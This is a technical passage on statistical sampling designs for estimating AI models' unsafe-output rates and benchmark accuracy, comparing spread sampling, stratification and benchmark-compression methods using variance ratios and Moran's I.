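If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, a variance computed from 10,000 of them has a relative standard error of √(2/9,999), or about 1.4%. A measured variance ratio of 0.90 is then accurate to within about 0.025. With 100 estimates, the relative standard error would be 14%, which is too large to detect a 10% gain.

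Step 4 checks the average and the variance separately because a combined measure can hide a bias. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which active testing was used to estimate a text classifier's accuracy. The root mean squared error stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 percentage points as the number of labels rose from 10 to 100. But from about 60 labels onwards, the estimates were too high on average, and the falling variance offset this growing bias. In the baseline, the average of 10,000 unbiased estimates has a standard error of 0.006 points, so a replay would also expose a mistake in the weights.

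The samples don't depend on the outcomes, so the evaluator can draw them once and reuse them for every model and every kind of unsafe output. With the simplest neighbour search, the whole replay would still require computing about two trillion distances for 20,000 prompts. Storing each prompt's few hundred nearest neighbours beforehand avoids most of this work.

The 1.4% covers only the randomness of the simulation. The larger uncertainty is whether the next model will fail on similar prompts. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use earlier models' results to choose which benchmark questions to keep. When the new models were more recent, came from other families or had a different range of scores, all of these methods had larger errors than random sampling. The model set aside in step 1 should therefore be newer than the others or come from a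 different developer. With several such models, the range of their variance ratios is more informative than any single ratio.

### A quicker check

The variance ratio depends on how often a prompt's outcome differs from those of nearby prompts. An evaluator can estimate it without drawing any samples by finding the N/n nearest neighbours of every prompt (40 in the baseline) and calculating the share of prompt–neighbour pairs with one safe and one unsafe output. Dividing this share by 2θ(1 − θ), the share for random pairs, gives the estimated variance ratio. If 3.53% of the 800,000 neighbour pairs in the baseline have different outcomes, compared with 3.92% of random pairs, the estimate is 0.90.

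This count can be badly wrong when the unsafe prompts are outliers. Suppose the 400 unsafe prompts in the baseline are strangely worded attacks, each far from everything else, including the other attacks. The 40 nearest neighbours of each attack are all safe, which gives 16,000 disagreeing pairs. No safe prompt has an attack among its own nearest 40, so there are no other disagreeing pairs. The share of pairs that disagree is 2%, and the estimated ratio is 0.51, although spreading can't reduce the variance in this case.

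Moran's I, the standard measure of similarity between neighbours in spatial statistics, avoids this problem. With k neighbours per prompt it is

I = Σ (y_i − θ)(y_j − θ) / [k N θ(1 − θ)], summing over each prompt i and its k neighbours j

For outcomes of 0 and 1, this simplifies to

I = R − S

where R is, as before, the average unsafe share around unsafe prompts, and S is the same average around safe ones. The estimated variance ratio is 1 − I. If every prompt is a neighbour of equally many others, this equals the result of the simple count. With the 400 outliers, R and S are both zero, so the estimated ratio is 1. In the pool with a sensitive topic, R is 11.4% and S is 1.8%, so the estimated ratio is 0.90, as calculated earlier.

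Both checks tend to overstate the gain, because the local pivotal method also pairs some prompts with others outside their nearest 40. A result close to 1 is therefore a good reason to stop, but a result of 0.8 still needs a replay. To see whether a small I could be due to chance, the evaluator can shuffle the outcomes among the prompts and recompute I a few hundred times. With 400 unsafe outputs scattered at random, I should differ from zero by only a few thousandths.

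Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) made a similar check for accuracy in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*. They measured each question's difficulty as the share of 66 models that answered it correctly. The correlation in difficulty between dropped questions and the nearest kept ones ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 on four benchmarks, compared with zero for random pairs. If these correlations are treated as rough values of Moran's I, they suggest variance ratios of 0.79 to 0.90. The gain for a single model would be smaller, since one right or wrong answer is much noisier than an average over 66 models.

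They also compared neighbours with other pairs of questions that matched in category and difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, a model got the same result on both questions in 64.2% of neighbouring pairs and 64.0% of matched pairs. So the embedding added almost no information beyond category and difficulty, which an evaluator can often get from labels and earlier results.

### Converting the ratio into prompts

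With a variance ratio of r, n spread prompts are about as precise as n/r randomly drawn ones. So 500 spread prompts are about as precise as 556 random ones at a ratio of 0.90, 510 at 0.98, and 667 at 0.75. Correcting for a finite pool changes these figures slightly, from 556 to 554 at a ratio of 0.90. If simulation error means the ratio could be anywhere from 0.875 to 0.925, the equivalent random sample is between 541 and 571 prompts.

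### What to compare it with

Simple random sampling is an easy design to beat if the evaluator already has harm categories or surrogate scores. A fair test therefore needs at least four alternatives, each with the same number of judgements:

- simple random sampling
- strata by harm category, sampled in proportion to their size
- strata by surrogate score, also sampled in proportion to their size
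- unequal inclusion probabilities based on the surrogate score

If the surrogate has to be run only for the test, the evaluator should deduct its cost from the judging budget of every design that uses it. When the spread sample has unequal probabilities, the evaluator should also test a design with the same probabilities but randomly paired prompts, as Robertson and colleagues did. Any difference between these two designs is then due to the spreading.

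The comparison also has to use the same estimator for both designs. In Mozer and colleagues' essay data, the plain average of a simple random sample had 3.31 times the variance of scoring every essay, compared with 1.93 times for the stratified estimate that used ChatGPT's predictions. More than half of that reduction came from the predictions, so comparing only these two figures would overstate the gain from stratifying.

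A random baseline's error should also be checked against the standard error formula. In *Less Is More*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) used clusters of embeddings to select 10% of 109,043 questions about telecoms standards. One model scored 71.3% on the full set and 77.7% on what they call random baseline sampling. A simple random sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so it would almost never be off by 6.4 points. They also describe this baseline as using embeddings from the original model, so it probably wasn't a simple random sample. The subset they chose using clusters was off by 0.7 points on average across five models, about twice the average error expected from simple random sampling.

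### Subsets chosen once and kept

Much of the research on more efficient evaluation concerns benchmark compression, in which researchers pick a small set of questions once and use it for every later model. Some of these methods also aim for diversity. For example, *k*-center selection, tested in *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from those already chosen. Nothing after the starting point is random, so there are no inclusion probabilities, even though the result may look like a spread sample.

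Suppose the sensitive topic makes up 20% of a diverse subset of the baseline pool when it should make up 10%. The plain average would then be about 3.4% instead of 2%, and there would be no way to detect the error from the 500 outcomes.

A very weak link between selection and risk is enough to cause a large error. For any subset, the error of the plain average equals

(correlation between being selected and being unsafe) × √((1 − f)/f) × (standard deviation of the outcomes)

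In the baseline, the second factor is 6.2 and the third is 0.14. A correlation of 0.01 therefore produces an error of 0.87 percentage points, over 40% of the true rate. Simple random sampling also produces small correlations, typically about 0.007, but they average to zero over repeated samples.

Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the problem using conversations that users had rated themselves. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled, then did not correct for this in the estimate. With 5% of the responses labelled, the correlation between being labelled and the rating had an absolute value of only 0.029. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. They add that using predictions in the estimate does not fix this, because the prediction errors in the sample are biased too.

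### How fixed subsets compare with random ones

Kjorvezir and colleagues' main experiment is the clearest test of diversity in an embedding. They linked every pair of prompts closer than a chosen distance, then looked for the largest set with no linked pair, known as a maximum independent set. They tried 2,558 combinations of benchmark, embedding, distance measure, threshold and algorithm. The table compares their recommended setting with 1,000 random subsets of the same size. The rank correlation measures how well a subset reproduces the full benchmark's ranking of the 66 models, and the error is how far off a subset's estimate of a model's accuracy is on average, in percentage points.

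| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Rank correlation, independent set | Rank correlation, random | Error, independent set | Error, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 116 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The rankings were about as good as with random subsets, but the errors were 1.6 to 3 times as large. Kjorvezir and colleagues explain that their method changes the mix of categories, which can shift all the models' scores in the same direction. On MMLU-Pro, a typical selection reduced the share of maths questions from 12.5% to 6.4% and raised biology from 5.9% to 11.7%. This helps to cover every subject, but a shift of that kind would bias an estimate of the unsafe-output rate. Different random seeds gave nearly identical rankings, so the method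 is reproducible, but its errors also recur from seed to seed.

Other researchers choose subsets by models' scores instead of the questions' text. Li and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models*, looked for subsets on which earlier models' scores matched their scores on the full benchmark. They tried keeping the best of up to 100 random subsets, and also tried simulated annealing, which swaps questions one at a time and occasionally accepts a worse subset. On three accuracy benchmarks, these two methods and plain random sampling had the smallest errors, ahead of clustering by earlier models' answers. Random sampling did well on average, but its results varied with the seed. It also preserved the distribution of question embeddings slightly better than annealing at five of the six subset sizes tested, so better coverage of the text does not explain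 the optimised subsets' accuracy.

Ling and colleagues measured the variation with 10,000 random subsets for each of 70 benchmarks. Most subsets had small errors, but a few had much larger ones. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores. If the average correlation between models is ρ, the standard deviation of the error averaged over models stays above √ρ times that of a single model's error, however many models are included. At ρ = 0.36, averaging over more models never reduces the standard deviation by more than 40%.

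Their remedy, BestRand, draws a pool four times the size of the final subset and runs five earlier models on it. It then draws 128 candidate subsets and keeps the one whose average scores are closest to the pool's. On the 44 text benchmarks, this reduced the average error from 2.11 to 1.73 points when keeping 20% of the questions, and from 7.37 to 6.27 when keeping 2%. The reduction at 20% corresponds to a variance ratio of roughly 0.67. Ling and colleagues also found that methods that used no scores from earlier models generally had much larger errors.

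BestRand changes the inclusion probabilities because it chooses among finished samples. The cube method could use the same information without changing them, by balancing the sample on the five earlier models' outcomes. This would be a natural addition to the replay, although unsafe outputs are rarer than wrong answers and may overlap less between models.

Some compression methods beat random sampling when they combine a subset with a statistical model of earlier results. In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), random sampling needed more than 400 questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU to match what such a method achieved with 100. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) improved on earlier methods with a standard regression, except when they had very little data. But Kawano and colleagues cite work in which no such method consistently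 beat a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones. An evaluator can still use the statistical model's predictions safely in a difference estimator.

### The closest studies to a direct test

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) is the study closest to a spread design. One of its methods samples questions evenly across a space, so that similar questions are unlikely to appear together. But the space comes from earlier models' answers, and the study tested whether a small sample ranks models by accuracy in the same order as the full benchmark. On the three larger benchmarks, random sampling was competitive with this and the other methods with about 250 or more questions. A safety sample of 500 is above that threshold, but the threshold could differ for estimating a low rate.

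Angell and colleagues have done the closest work on harmful outcomes, but they sample many outputs from a fixed prompt and do not address which prompts to draw.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, provide the best evidence that neighbouring prompts share attack outcomes. They ran two 2.8-billion-parameter models 25 times on each prompt in four attack sets from Garak, a security testing tool. They then grouped the prompts by their embeddings and tested how well the groups predicted attack success on held-out prompts. Grouping reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%, compared with using one success rate for all prompts. The rarest outcome, the model inventing a JavaScript package, occurred about 4% of the time, and grouping reduced its prediction error by 20% to 25%.

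These results are encouraging for pools built from attack templates but may not carry over to more varied pools. Llewellyn and colleagues also measured how tightly each set's embeddings cluster, on a scale where 0.5 means no clustering and 1 means very strong clustering. The Garak sets scored 0.73 to 0.88, while three sets of harmful requests from HarmBench scored 0.61 to 0.66. Their method gives every cluster equal weight, so it doesn't estimate the rate over the pool. For one attack set, it changed a model's estimated success rate from 31% to 26%.

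A first direct trial may not need new model runs. Anyone with access to Mishra and colleagues' individual results could embed their 6,000 prompts, choose the sampling settings using six of the seven models, and simulate the sampling on the seventh model's results.
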